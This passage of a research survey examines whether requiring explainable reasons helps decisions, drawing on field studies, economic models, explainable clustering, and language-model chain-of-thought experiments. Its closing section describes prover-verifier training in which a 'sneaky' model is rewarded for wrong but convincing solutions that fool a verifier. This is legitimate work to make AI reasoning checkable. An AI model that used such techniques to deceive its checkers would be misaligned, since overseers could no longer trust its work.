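After the Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its policy committee's meetings, newer members seem to have prepared more thoroughly for the discussion of the economy, citing more figures and covering more topics. When discussing policy, they took less part in the back-and-forth and spoke more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Earlier work by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had also found that members became less willing to voice disagreement after 1993. This pattern resembles the laboratory finding that accountable people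 often work harder but shift towards the known views of their audience.

To weigh better preparation against greater conformity, Hansen, McMahon and Prat measured how often other members later took up the topics each speaker had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure, so they concluded that the gain in preparation outweighed the conformity. But colleagues can take up bad ideas too, and the study did not test whether the committee set interest rates any better. Members may also have moved their tentative thoughts into unrecorded private conversations. If they did, the committee may have lost less debate than the transcripts suggest, but outsiders saw less of how it reached its decisions.

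### Control and explanation

The seven studies differ both in what changed and in what the researchers could count:

| Setting | What put pressure on the decision-maker | What researchers counted | What they could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing in Punjab | A monitor who could withhold payment | Prices | Dishonest officers attracted later |
| Indian bank branches | A superior who could overrule the decision | Lending, late payment and returns | Benefits elsewhere in the bank |
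| Foreign aid | Targets set by headquarters | Success ratings | Other differences between agencies |
| Nigerian civil service | Monitoring and incentives | Completed work | Freedom given to staff who were already good |
| Antibiotics | A note that colleagues could read | Unnecessary prescriptions | Needed prescriptions deterred |
| New York police | A description that superiors could read | Share of stops yielding evidence | Useful stops deterred |
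| US central bank | Publication after five years | What members said | Quality of the interest-rate decisions |

The studies of purchasing, banking, aid and the Nigerian civil service measured the effects of control in general. None tested a new rule that simply asked officials or managers to explain their decisions. An officer in Punjab could not pay a supplier if the monitor objected to the paperwork, whereas a doctor who typed a weak reason could still prescribe. Some of the harm came from delay, targets or the threat of being overruled, and a reason requirement need not involve any of these. The results therefore do not show how much requiring legible reasons harms performance, though they do indicate what may happen when a superior uses reasons as grounds for refusal.

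The evidence from doctors and police is limited in a different way, because both groups were probably acting too often and had to give reasons only when they acted. Anything that made acting more troublesome could have helped, even if writing a reason didn't improve their thinking. In Liu's experiment with Chinese judges, a one-minute wait reduced bias about as much as writing reasons did. A trial could test this by making some doctors wait before prescribing and asking others for a written reason. It could also require reasons when doctors decide not to prescribe.

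The same kind of rule could do harm where people act too rarely. If nurses had to write a justification before calling the emergency team, they would probably make fewer calls, and a larger share of those calls might turn out to be necessary. A hospital that looked only at that share would think the rule had worked. To find out whether the rule had made care worse, it would have to count the patients who deteriorated without a call.

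The bank and police studies also suggest when unexplained judgement is worth keeping. Lending got worse when a junior manager gained another superior, while stops became more productive when officers had to describe their grounds. One likely reason is that the bank held its managers responsible for bad loans for up to three years after they moved to another branch, so they had reason to learn which borrowers repay and found out when they were wrong. A police officer who stopped an innocent person seldom suffered for it and had less to learn from the mistake. Ward nurses are more like the bank managers, since they often find out within a shift or two whether a patient who worried them got worse.

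## Mathematical models of decisions limited to what can be explained

Economists and computer scientists have used mathematical models to work out when limiting people or programs to explainable decisions makes those decisions worse and when it can make them better, though their conclusions apply only where the models' assumptions hold. A model lets researchers change one thing and keep the rest fixed, whereas a new rule in a field study often changes several things at once, such as delay, supervision and staffing.

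### What a restriction can do

If a decision-maker always picks the option with the best expected result, taking options away cannot improve that result, because the best remaining option is never better than the best of the original set. A rule that people may decide only on what they can explain takes options away.

A bank's loan decisions show how large the loss can be. The bank gains 1 if a borrower repays, loses 1 if the borrower doesn't, and gets nothing if it refuses the loan. There are four equally common kinds of applicant:

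| Income | Loan officer's impression | Chance of repaying | Expected gain from lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Good | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| High | Bad | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Low | Good | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Low | Bad | 0.2 | −0.6 |

An officer who uses both cues lends to the two kinds of applicant with a positive expected gain and earns (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 4, or 0.30 per applicant. An officer who can't explain the impression must decide on income alone. High-income applicants repay 65% of the time, for an expected gain of 0.30 each, while low-income applicants repay 45% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.10 each. The officer therefore lends only to the high-income half and earns 0.15 per applicant, so the rule costs the bank half its profit.

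The same rule can also help. Suppose applicants who make a good impression are no more likely to repay than the rest, but the officer trusts the impression and ignores income. The officer then lends to a random half of the applicants, 55% of whom repay, and earns 0.05 per applicant. Requiring the officer to decide on income would triple that to 0.15. It would do the same for a bank whose officer lent to friends, if the friends were no more likely than average to repay. Neither case contradicts the general result, because the officer could have used income without the rule but chose not to.

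A bank may not know which of its officers have good judgement. If a share *s* of them have useful impressions and the others have worthless ones, letting them all follow their impressions earns 0.30*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) per applicant. This is more than 0.15 only if *s* is above 40%. A bank that tracked how each officer's loans turned out could do better than either policy by exempting only the officers with good records.

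The general result also assumes that thinking takes no effort and that nobody else uses the reasons. An applicant who learns that income was the problem can, for example, come back with proof of a pay rise. In prover-verifier theory, too, the benefit of a legible solution comes from someone else checking it. So when requiring reasons improves results, it must have corrected an error, a bias or self-interest, saved effort, or given other people reasons they could use.

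### Information that a superior cannot check

The loan officer in the example already has an impression of each applicant. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, Stein (2002) asks whether officers would bother to form one if a superior could overrule them. His model concerns soft information, which only the person who gathered it can verify. For example, a loan officer may come to believe that the president of a small company is honest, prudent and hardworking. The officer can easily write this down, so it is not tacit knowledge. But the superior has no reason to believe it, because an officer who wants more money to lend could write the same about any borrower. The tax returns in a mortgage application, by contrast, are hard information, because anyone can check them.

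In the model, two managers each oversee two projects, and each project is equally likely to be good or bad. A manager who researches the projects may find out whether each one is good. If the managers run separate firms, each always has two units of capital to invest. If they work under a chief executive, the executive may give all four units to one manager after learning that both of that manager's projects are good.

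Stein suggests plausible returns of 0.05 for one unit in a bad project, 0.10 for one unit in a good project, and 0.19 for two units in a good project. An independent manager who knows which projects are good expects to earn 0.17, against 0.15 for one who doesn't, so research is worth 0.02. Under a chief executive who always spots a manager with two good projects, research is worth only 0.015, because a manager who has found one good project sometimes loses the capital before investing it, and the research is wasted.

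Putting the same returns into Stein's formulas shows what is at stake:

| Who allocates the capital | What the managers know | Total expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent managers | Which projects are good | 0.340 |
| Chief executive | Which projects are good | 0.348 |
| Chief executive | Nothing, because they have stopped doing research | 0.318 |

The chief executive improves results by moving money to where it is most useful, but only if the managers keep learning about their projects. People have less reason to learn things they can't act on or convince anyone of. The loan example leaves out this weaker incentive, which is one possible explanation for the losses on small loans when Indian bank branches gained a layer of management.

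When managers can prove what they have found, the model gives the opposite result. They do more research than independent managers would, because good evidence wins them more capital. But one manager's extra capital comes from the other, so a convincing report is worth much more to its author than to the firm. Managers may therefore collect facts they can prove instead of facts that would tell them more. Stein expects such firms to produce reports that are "very well-documented, but ultimately not terribly informative".

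Stein assumes that managers want to control as much money as possible and that bonuses don't affect them. A bank that paid its officers according to how many borrowers repaid might keep them gathering soft information even if a superior could overrule them. Still, the model fits some studies Stein cites, which found that lending to small businesses fell after large banks bought small ones. Other local banks picked up many of the dropped loans, which suggests that many of those loans were sound.

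Stein later wrote that his idea of soft information follows Hayek's account of local knowledge, which some economists also see in Scott's metis. Soft information can become hard over time. The average distance between small American firms and their lenders grew from 16 miles in the 1970s to 68 miles in the 1990s. The researchers who measured this took it as a sign that lenders were relying more on hard information, which they can use without meeting the borrower.

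### When watching makes experts conform

People may also ignore useful information to look competent. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert whose career depends on seeming skilled. The model separates observing the expert's decision from observing its result, much as research on accountability separates process from outcome.

Prat's abstract worked example can be put in terms of fund managers who decide whether to buy a share. Half of all shares rise and half fall. Half of the managers are skilled, but they don't know it. Skilled managers always recognise a share that will rise, but can only guess about one that will fall. Unskilled managers guess every time.

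If clients see only whether each decision was right, managers do best by following their own judgement, and they are right five times in eight. Now suppose clients also see what each manager decided. If they believed that managers were following their own judgement, they would estimate the chance that a manager was skilled as follows:

| Decision | Share rises | Share falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
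| Reject | 0 | 1/2 |

Buying never looks worse than rejecting, and it looks much better if the share rises. So even a manager who expects a share to fall will buy it. Once every manager buys every share, they are right only half the time. Clients can also no longer tell skilled managers from unskilled ones, because they all behave alike.

This happens only when one opinion is a much stronger sign of skill than the other. If skilled managers could recognise at least 75% of falling shares, instead of guessing, managers would follow their judgement even when clients were watching. Clients would then gain by watching, because they would learn more about who was skilled. Letting clients see results also helps, because the fear of being wrong discourages managers from conforming. Prat therefore expects secrecy to be most useful before the results are known. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest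 freedom of information law, does not let citizens see the papers behind a public decision until officials have carried it out.

Prat cites a 1992 study that found lower returns in American pension funds than in mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to professional clients, while people who buy mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. The two kinds of fund differ in other ways, so the study is weak support for Prat's model. Growing conformity among US central bankers, whom Prat later studied, also fits the model.

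The model covers visible decisions but not stated reasons, and adding reasons could change the result. A manager who bought against their own judgement would have to invent a case for buying. Requiring reasons would discourage conformity if clients could tell that the case was invented, but otherwise managers would learn to write the expected case.

### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplifying a rule can make it less accurate and less fair, even though one reason to want simple rules is that they seem fairer, since everybody can see what counts. In their model, a college or an employer ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. An applicant's true quality depends on their features and not on their group, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that go with high quality. A simple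 rule uses only some of the features and gives everyone who is alike in those features the same average score.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any such simple rule there is a more complex one that does at least as well on both the average quality of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group, however many applicants are admitted. For some number of places, the complex rule is strictly better on both. Their proof uses a set of applicants to whom the simple rule gives the same score, and which includes either disadvantaged applicants who are better than the set's average or advantaged applicants who are worse. Scoring those applicants separately moves better applicants up the ranking and raises the share of disadvantaged applicants near the top.

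They also show that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate. In the bank example, 70% of high-income applicants from one group might make a good impression, compared with 30% from another group of the same size. An officer who uses both income and impression does not need to know an applicant's group. But if the officer can use only income, group membership becomes informative, because high-income applicants repay 75% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second. A bank that could not afford to lend to all of them would profit by favouring the first group.

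Something like this may have happened when some American localities banned employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr in which racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after these bans. One interpretation is that employers without the records used race as a substitute.

The theorem does not quantify the complex rule's advantage, which could be tiny. The better rule may also have to treat the two groups differently, which the law sometimes forbids. The model assumes that the full set of features gives an unbiased measure of quality. But a loan officer's impression may reflect prejudice, in which case leaving it out could make lending fairer.

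### The price of explainability

The general result about restrictions shows that limiting a perfect decision-maker to explainable options cannot improve its decisions, but it does not show how much worse they can get. Computer scientists have worked out how much worse for clustering, the task of sorting items into groups of similar ones. For example, a supermarket might sort its customers into ten groups by age, income and purchases. A program that does this well may weigh every feature at once, which leaves no short explanation of why a customer is in a particular group.

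Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, call a clustering explainable if a small tree of yes-or-no questions produces it, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether a customer is over 40. With *k* groups, at most *k* − 1 questions explain why an item is in its group. The cost of a clustering measures how far items lie from the centres of their groups. For *k*-medians, it is the sum of the distances, where each distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. For *k*-means, it is the sum of the squared straight-line distances. The price of explainability is the lowest cost of any explainable clustering divided by the lowest cost of any clustering, for the data that make this ratio largest.

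Dasgupta and colleagues proved the first limits on this price, and Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, tightened them:

| Result | *k*-medians | *k*-means |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups (2020) | At most 2 | At most 4 |
| *k* groups (2020) | Between order log *k* and order *k* | Between order log *k* and order *k*² |
| *k* groups (2023) | At most 1 + *H*; at least about ln *k* | Between order *k* and order *k* ln ln *k* |

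Here "order *k*" means growing in proportion to *k*, and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1). For *k*-medians, the total distance in an explainable clustering therefore need never be more than about 3.8 times that of the best clustering with 10 groups, or 6.2 times with 100. The ratio can be much higher for *k*-means, because squaring the distances greatly increases the effect of putting an item in a distant group. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) gives an example dataset in which any single question multiplies the total squared distance by order *k*.

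The sum *H* comes from a procedure that starts with the best clustering and keeps choosing questions at random from those that separate some of its centres, until every centre is alone. Suppose an item is at distance *d* from its own centre, and the other *k* − 1 centres are all at a much greater distance *D*, each in a different direction. The chance that a question cuts the item off from a given centre is proportional to that centre's distance, so the first question cuts it off from its own centre with a probability of about *d* ÷ [(*k* − 1)*D*]. The item would then end up at distance *D*, so this risk adds about *d* ÷ (*k* − 1) to its expected distance. After one of the distant centres has been separated, the next question adds about *d* ÷ (*k* − 2), and so on up to *d*. Including the original distance *d*, the total is about *d*(1 + *H*). Gupta and colleagues proved that no arrangement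 of the centres is worse than this one.

The procedure depends on chance, but an AI research agent has since proved that a program can guarantee the same limit without randomness if the number of groups or features is fixed (Kulkarni, 2026, *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I*).

These are worst cases, and real data may be much easier to explain. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) shows that when the data form well-separated clumps with few outliers, the price of explainability is usually close to 1, even with many clumps. The price also depends on what counts as an explanation. *SpEx* (2025) notes that a more permissive kind of tree can reproduce any *k*-means clustering exactly, which brings the price down to 1, although such trees are arguably harder to follow.

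### Readable and opaque prediction models

A restriction does not reduce performance if one of the remaining options is as good as the best original option. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this is common for programs that predict outcomes such as crime or loan default. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. In her experience, when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones.

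One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules did about as well. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand instead of fitting it to data, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest no better than readable ones.

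In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models predicted default as well as opaque ones, and one readable model won a prize. Rudin helped develop that model and the method behind the three rules, so she is not neutral, but she has worked on enough such problems to know where readable models succeed.

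Her explanation is that many different models fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If there are enough of these models and they vary enough, at least one is probably simple. As evidence, she points out that very different methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data. A good readable model is therefore likely but not guaranteed, and finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time. The argument should be weaker where there is enough data to tell the best models apart.

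Readable models have practical advantages that don't show up when models are compared on a fixed set of data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on the same data. Understanding the models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions more than the choice of method did. Short rules also leave less room for clerical errors. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake. A judge who can read the rule can also tell which other factors to consider. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

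None of this shows that the loan officer's impression can be ignored without loss. Rudin compares models that use the same recorded data, but the loss in the loan example came from leaving out information that was never recorded.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) reaches a less favourable conclusion about simple models. It considers a regulator that does not fully share a lender's aims and cannot understand the lender's complex model. The regulator can either allow only models simple enough to read in full, or allow complex models and audit them by setting limits on a simple summary of what each model does.

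If the regulator requires a simple model, it can choose the one it wants, but that model omits any part of the ideal prediction that is too complex for it. With an audit, the regulator controls only what appears in the summary, so it cannot correct any part of its disagreement with the lender that the summary fails to capture. Auditing is therefore better when the disagreement is easier to describe simply than the ideal prediction is.

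An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor examines. Suppose a home-equity credit line is a sign of a good borrower in normal times but a risky one in a recession. A lender who cares about average profits will count it in the borrower's favour, but a regulator worried about recessions will not want the lender to. A summary of how the model treats past defaults might describe the model better overall, but it would not reveal this disagreement.

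Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 credit records of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. In one test, the regulator wanted minority and other applicants to have similar chances of approval:

| Policy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no oversight | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | About 3.5 points |
| Complex model, audit of the features that best summarise it | 0.9 points |
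| Complex model, audit of the features most related to group differences | Close to zero |

The simple model was also considerably worse at predicting who would repay. So on these data, both the lender and the regulator were better off with an audited complex model. But the test was a simulation on past records, and the theory behind it assumes the regulator knows as much about borrowers as the lender does. A real regulator might not know which features to audit.

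Blattner et al. and Rudin both studied credit and seem to disagree about whether readable models are good enough, partly because they tested different models. The simple model in Blattner et al.'s lending study was a linear formula using a few key variables. Rudin's example from the FICO contest was an additive model, which adds up a separate score for each feature and can be much more flexible. A rule that permits only the simplest formulas may therefore reduce accuracy more than one with a broader definition of "readable".

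The two policies also serve different people. A regulator can use an audit to learn how a model treats borrowers in general. A rejected applicant who suspects a mistake needs the reasons for her own rejection. She can get those from a readable model, but a summary of an opaque model may get them wrong.

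## Experiments in which language models reason in words before answering

A language model can answer the same question with and without written reasoning, and it keeps no memory of its earlier attempt. Researchers can therefore compare a model with itself, which is hard to do with people. In these experiments, the model doesn't have to convince anyone with its reasoning and gains nothing by making it clear. This makes them similar to experiments in which people thought aloud or described a face, and they don't show what happens when a decision-maker owes someone an explanation.

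A model that reasons in words before answering uses more computation than one that answers directly, because it does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from this extra computation. Where written reasoning lowers performance, it does so despite the extra computation.

### Where written reasoning helps

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between models that wrote a chain of thought and models that answered directly. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with written reasoning and 56.1% without it. In a broad test of academic knowledge, up to 95% of the gain came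 from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Writing out the steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, but models did better still when they planned the calculation and a conventional program carried it out.

Reasoning also helps newer models, including on tasks outside mathematics. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on sorting astronomical observations into five classes. Reasoning before answering raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and a large Qwen model by 7 to 12 points, but made the smallest model tested less accurate. Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. *Exstill* (2026) cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose average over eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% at a higher setting, at which it wrote about two and a half times as much text. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT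 Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the improvement in models since GPT-4 has come from reasoning they write out.

### Six tasks on which words hurt people

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks on which written reasoning makes language models perform worse. From psychology research, they took six kinds of task on which verbal thinking had made people do worse. Written reasoning clearly lowered the models' performance on three of the six. The models were among the best of 2024, but much stronger ones have since replaced them.

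One of the three used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules for putting letters in order. People who have seen enough valid strings can often recognise new ones without being able to say how. The researchers created 100 grammars, showed the models 15 valid strings from each, and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the new strings did, and the others had one letter changed, so guessing would score 50%. The main results over 4,400 questions were as follows:

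| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get worse, and three other Llama models lost only about two points each. Reasoning could mislead a model, as when GPT-4o wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, though several had five or six, and then rejected a valid string for having only six. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a good method for this task, raised its accuracy only to 68.4%.

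The paper's largest reported drop, 36.3 points, is the difference between two models' scores on a sample of 440 questions. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when it answered immediately, and OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the researchers could not switch off, scored 57.7%. Other differences between the models could account for part of that gap, so the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is better evidence of reasoning's effect.

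The face task was based on the robbery experiment. A model saw a computer-generated face and had to pick out the same person from five other pictures, all of which matched the same description of age group, race, gender, eyes and hair. All six models tested did worse after reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The results for two of the six mean little, because those models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even when they answered immediately. Describing the hair and eyes could not have singled out the right picture, but this cannot fully explain the decline, because GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 61% to 32% when the researchers used faces with different descriptions.

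For the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two categories, going through the list up to 15 times and finding out after each guess whether it was right. One feature predicted the category of eight vehicles but not the other two. The licence plate identified each vehicle, so a model could get everything right by looking up its earlier answers. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten because it kept applying the rule that worked for only eight vehicles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also took more than twice as many passes when they reasoned first. The harm disappeared when the researchers told the models to match licence plates.

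The other three tasks showed no consistent harm, and Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for each:

| Task | Effect of written reasoning on models | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether two statements contradict each other | GPT-4o rose from about 52% to 94% on two of three question sets; Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly lost 3 to 8 points | Models learn formal logic from their training text, while the people tested had no training in it |
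| Judging how much water a cup needs so that it spills at the same tilt as another | No significant change | People do better by imagining the movement, which models probably cannot do |
| Choosing the best of four apartments from many facts | Mostly better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 81% to 95% when the best apartment stood out most | A model can refer back to every fact, while people have to remember them |

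These reasons are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately. They also acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed whatever made the tasks hard for people. Another possible explanation for the apartment result is that thinking does people little harm either, as in Thorsteinson and Withrow's experiment.

Liu and colleagues checked whether psychology had helped them find tasks on which reasoning lowers performance. They drew 100,000 random samples from 378 earlier comparisons by Sprague and colleagues, and none had as large an average loss as their own six tasks. However, this test was not very demanding, because the earlier comparisons included many mathematical and logical problems, on which reasoning usually helps.

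### Results from newer models

In models released since then, reasoning still sometimes lowers accuracy, but usually on particular kinds of question. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) gave models 100 short brainteasers, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby agency to return a rental car. Reasoning raised the overall accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about 3 points each, but GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on questions about simple physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the scope of a word. Each model gained at least as many points as it lost there on questions about what people mean in social situations. Each category had only five questions, so one or two questions could produce any of these category-level changes.

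Larger sets of questions also give mixed results. In *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.6-27B identified palindromes correctly 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it, while Gemma4-31B was about equally accurate either way.

Some of the newer evidence resembles the face and grammar results. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.6 points on locating things in pictures and 4.8 on counting them, but raised it by 6.1 on mathematics with pictures. Models rechecked the picture less and less as they reasoned. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could work out hidden rules in chess, poker, dice and blackjack from a few examples, and found that models built to reason often did worse than ordinary ones. If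 a model splits the problem up badly at the start, the mistake affects every later step.

A report that long reasoning harms models' judgments about other people's beliefs is less convincing. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on stories that required tracking, for example, what one character thinks another believes. On the hardest set, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.693 at the highest, though the setting made little difference on two other sets. DeepSeek-R1's errors on the hardest set were concentrated in answers of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But where possible, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens (the pieces in which models produce text), which is roughly that length, so many of the failures may be answers that were cut off. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 without reasoning, 0.481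 with its normal reasoning, and 0.706 when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, so a moderate amount of reasoning helped.

Reasoning can also change an answer without making it clearly wrong. If someone says that some students passed, listeners usually infer that not all did, although the sentence would still be true if they all had. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that reasoning made GPT-5 and 30 of 40 open models take "some" or "or" more literally. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B drew the usual inference from "some" 28 points less often. When the researchers stopped its reasoning early, it drew the inference more often than it did without reasoning, so the later reasoning must have reversed the effect. DeepSeek-V4 changed in the opposite direction. Reasoning generally improved models' understanding of indirect answers and figures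 of speech.

A model may still reason in words after its reasoning setting is switched off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out some reasoning in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Stricter instructions to give only the answer lowered average accuracy on such questions by about 15 points across five models, but accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions changed little. Comparing models' accuracy with the setting on and off may therefore understate how much they benefit from reasoning in words.

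### Correct answers abandoned

A model may reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one as it keeps reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens by cutting off a model's reasoning at each step and making it answer. They mostly tested open models on questions with pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a model called VL-Rethinker got 70.5% right with no reasoning and 73.0% with its usual reasoning. It would have got 84.9% if it had always stopped the first time it had the right answer, so on about 12% of the problems it reached the right answer but finally gave a wrong one.

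No model could achieve the higher figure in practice, because it would need to know the correct answer to know when to stop reasoning. The figure also includes lucky guesses, since a model that keeps switching between four options will probably pick the right one at some point. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models lost correct answers more often when they had to write their own answers (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), where lucky guesses are easier. Existing methods for stopping early shortened the reasoning by up to half but did not prevent these losses.

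Reasoning also corrects mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on tests requiring a lot of reasoning, models trained to reason recovered from errors 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary models, although the ordinary models recovered more often on one logic test. In almost all of Caldarella and colleagues' comparisons, models still did better with the usual reasoning than with none, so although the abandoned answers show how much reasoning could improve, they don't justify going without it.

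### How far the parallel with people holds

The human and model results match most closely on the task with exceptions, where people who had to explain also kept relying on the broad rule. The procedures differed slightly, because people explained after learning the right answer, whereas the models reasoned before guessing. A single instruction removed the harm in models, which suggests that the harm came from what they reasoned about rather than from reasoning itself.

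The resemblance is weaker for faces. Witnesses had to remember the robber, and the harm depended on when they described him. The models could refer back to the first picture throughout, so their accuracy could fall without any change to a memory. One explanation could still cover both cases. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe language as a compressed code that discards much of what the senses supply. A person or model that relies on the description would then miss differences that the words leave out.

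Extra thinking may have opposite effects on how literally people and most models interpret "some". Kou and colleagues cite experiments in which people under time pressure were less likely to infer "not all" from the word. Most of the models, however, were less likely to infer it after reasoning at length. Other psychologists dispute the human result.

Models can also have something like tacit knowledge. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) found that leading models could draw some things accurately from memory but could not describe them accurately in words. If such a model had to base its decisions on its own descriptions, it would lose the use of some of what it knows, much as a nurse would if she could act only on the signs she could name. The experiments with written reasoning do not measure that loss, because a model that reasons in words can still use what it has not written down.

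## Training language models to give solutions that can be checked

The models in the previous experiments were not rewarded for making their reasoning clear. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for solving school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could check. This made giving checkable reasons part of the training.

### A game between a prover and a verifier

The verifier scores each of the prover's solutions from 0 to 1 according to how likely it is to be correct. Ideally, the pair would have two properties:

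- completeness: the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier gives each of those solutions a score of 1;
- soundness: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A verifier that accepted everything would never reject a correct solution, but it would not be sound, because it would also accept incorrect ones. Rejecting everything would make it sound but useless. Real models can't be perfectly sound or accept every correct solution, so the researchers aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that is hard to fool.

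A verifier needs practice on subtle mistakes to learn to spot them. The researchers therefore prompted a single prover to play two roles. In the helpful role it had to write correct, convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role it had to write wrong but convincing ones. Training went in rounds, each with the same steps:

1. Train a verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
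2. Train a prover by reinforcement learning, giving it one of the two roles at random and rewarding solutions that fit the role and convince the verifier.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the training material for the next verifier.

Each round started with both models in their original state, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. In the main experiment, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

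The reward for each solution depended on how convincing the verifier found it compared with others the prover had written for the same problem in the same role. A solution that was less convincing than average got a flat penalty. A more convincing one gained points if it fitted the role and lost points if it did not, in proportion to how convincing it was. The helpful prover therefore gained points for convincing correct solutions and lost points for convincing wrong ones.

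The researchers also tried giving the same low score to every solution that didn't fit the role, however convincing it was, but this worked less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier recognise sneaky solutions without checking the mathematics. Under the main reward, the styles grew so alike that in the last round a small program could hardly tell which role had produced a solution.

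Kirchner and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised version of the game, completeness and soundness hold exactly when neither side can do better by changing its strategy. If the verifier accepted a wrong solution, the sneaky prover would write that solution, and the verifier would then do better by rejecting it. The proof assumes that the prover can follow any strategy and always finds its best response. Real models don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

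### What people could check

The prover trained only for correct answers began to write longer solutions that solved each question in several ways, and later its solutions became unintelligible. In the 45-second checks, 75 people made 15,983 judgements and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Training for correctness alone reduced the checkers' accuracy most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

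Over successive rounds of training with the verifier, by contrast, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The researchers were surprised that solutions written for a small model also became easier for people to judge.

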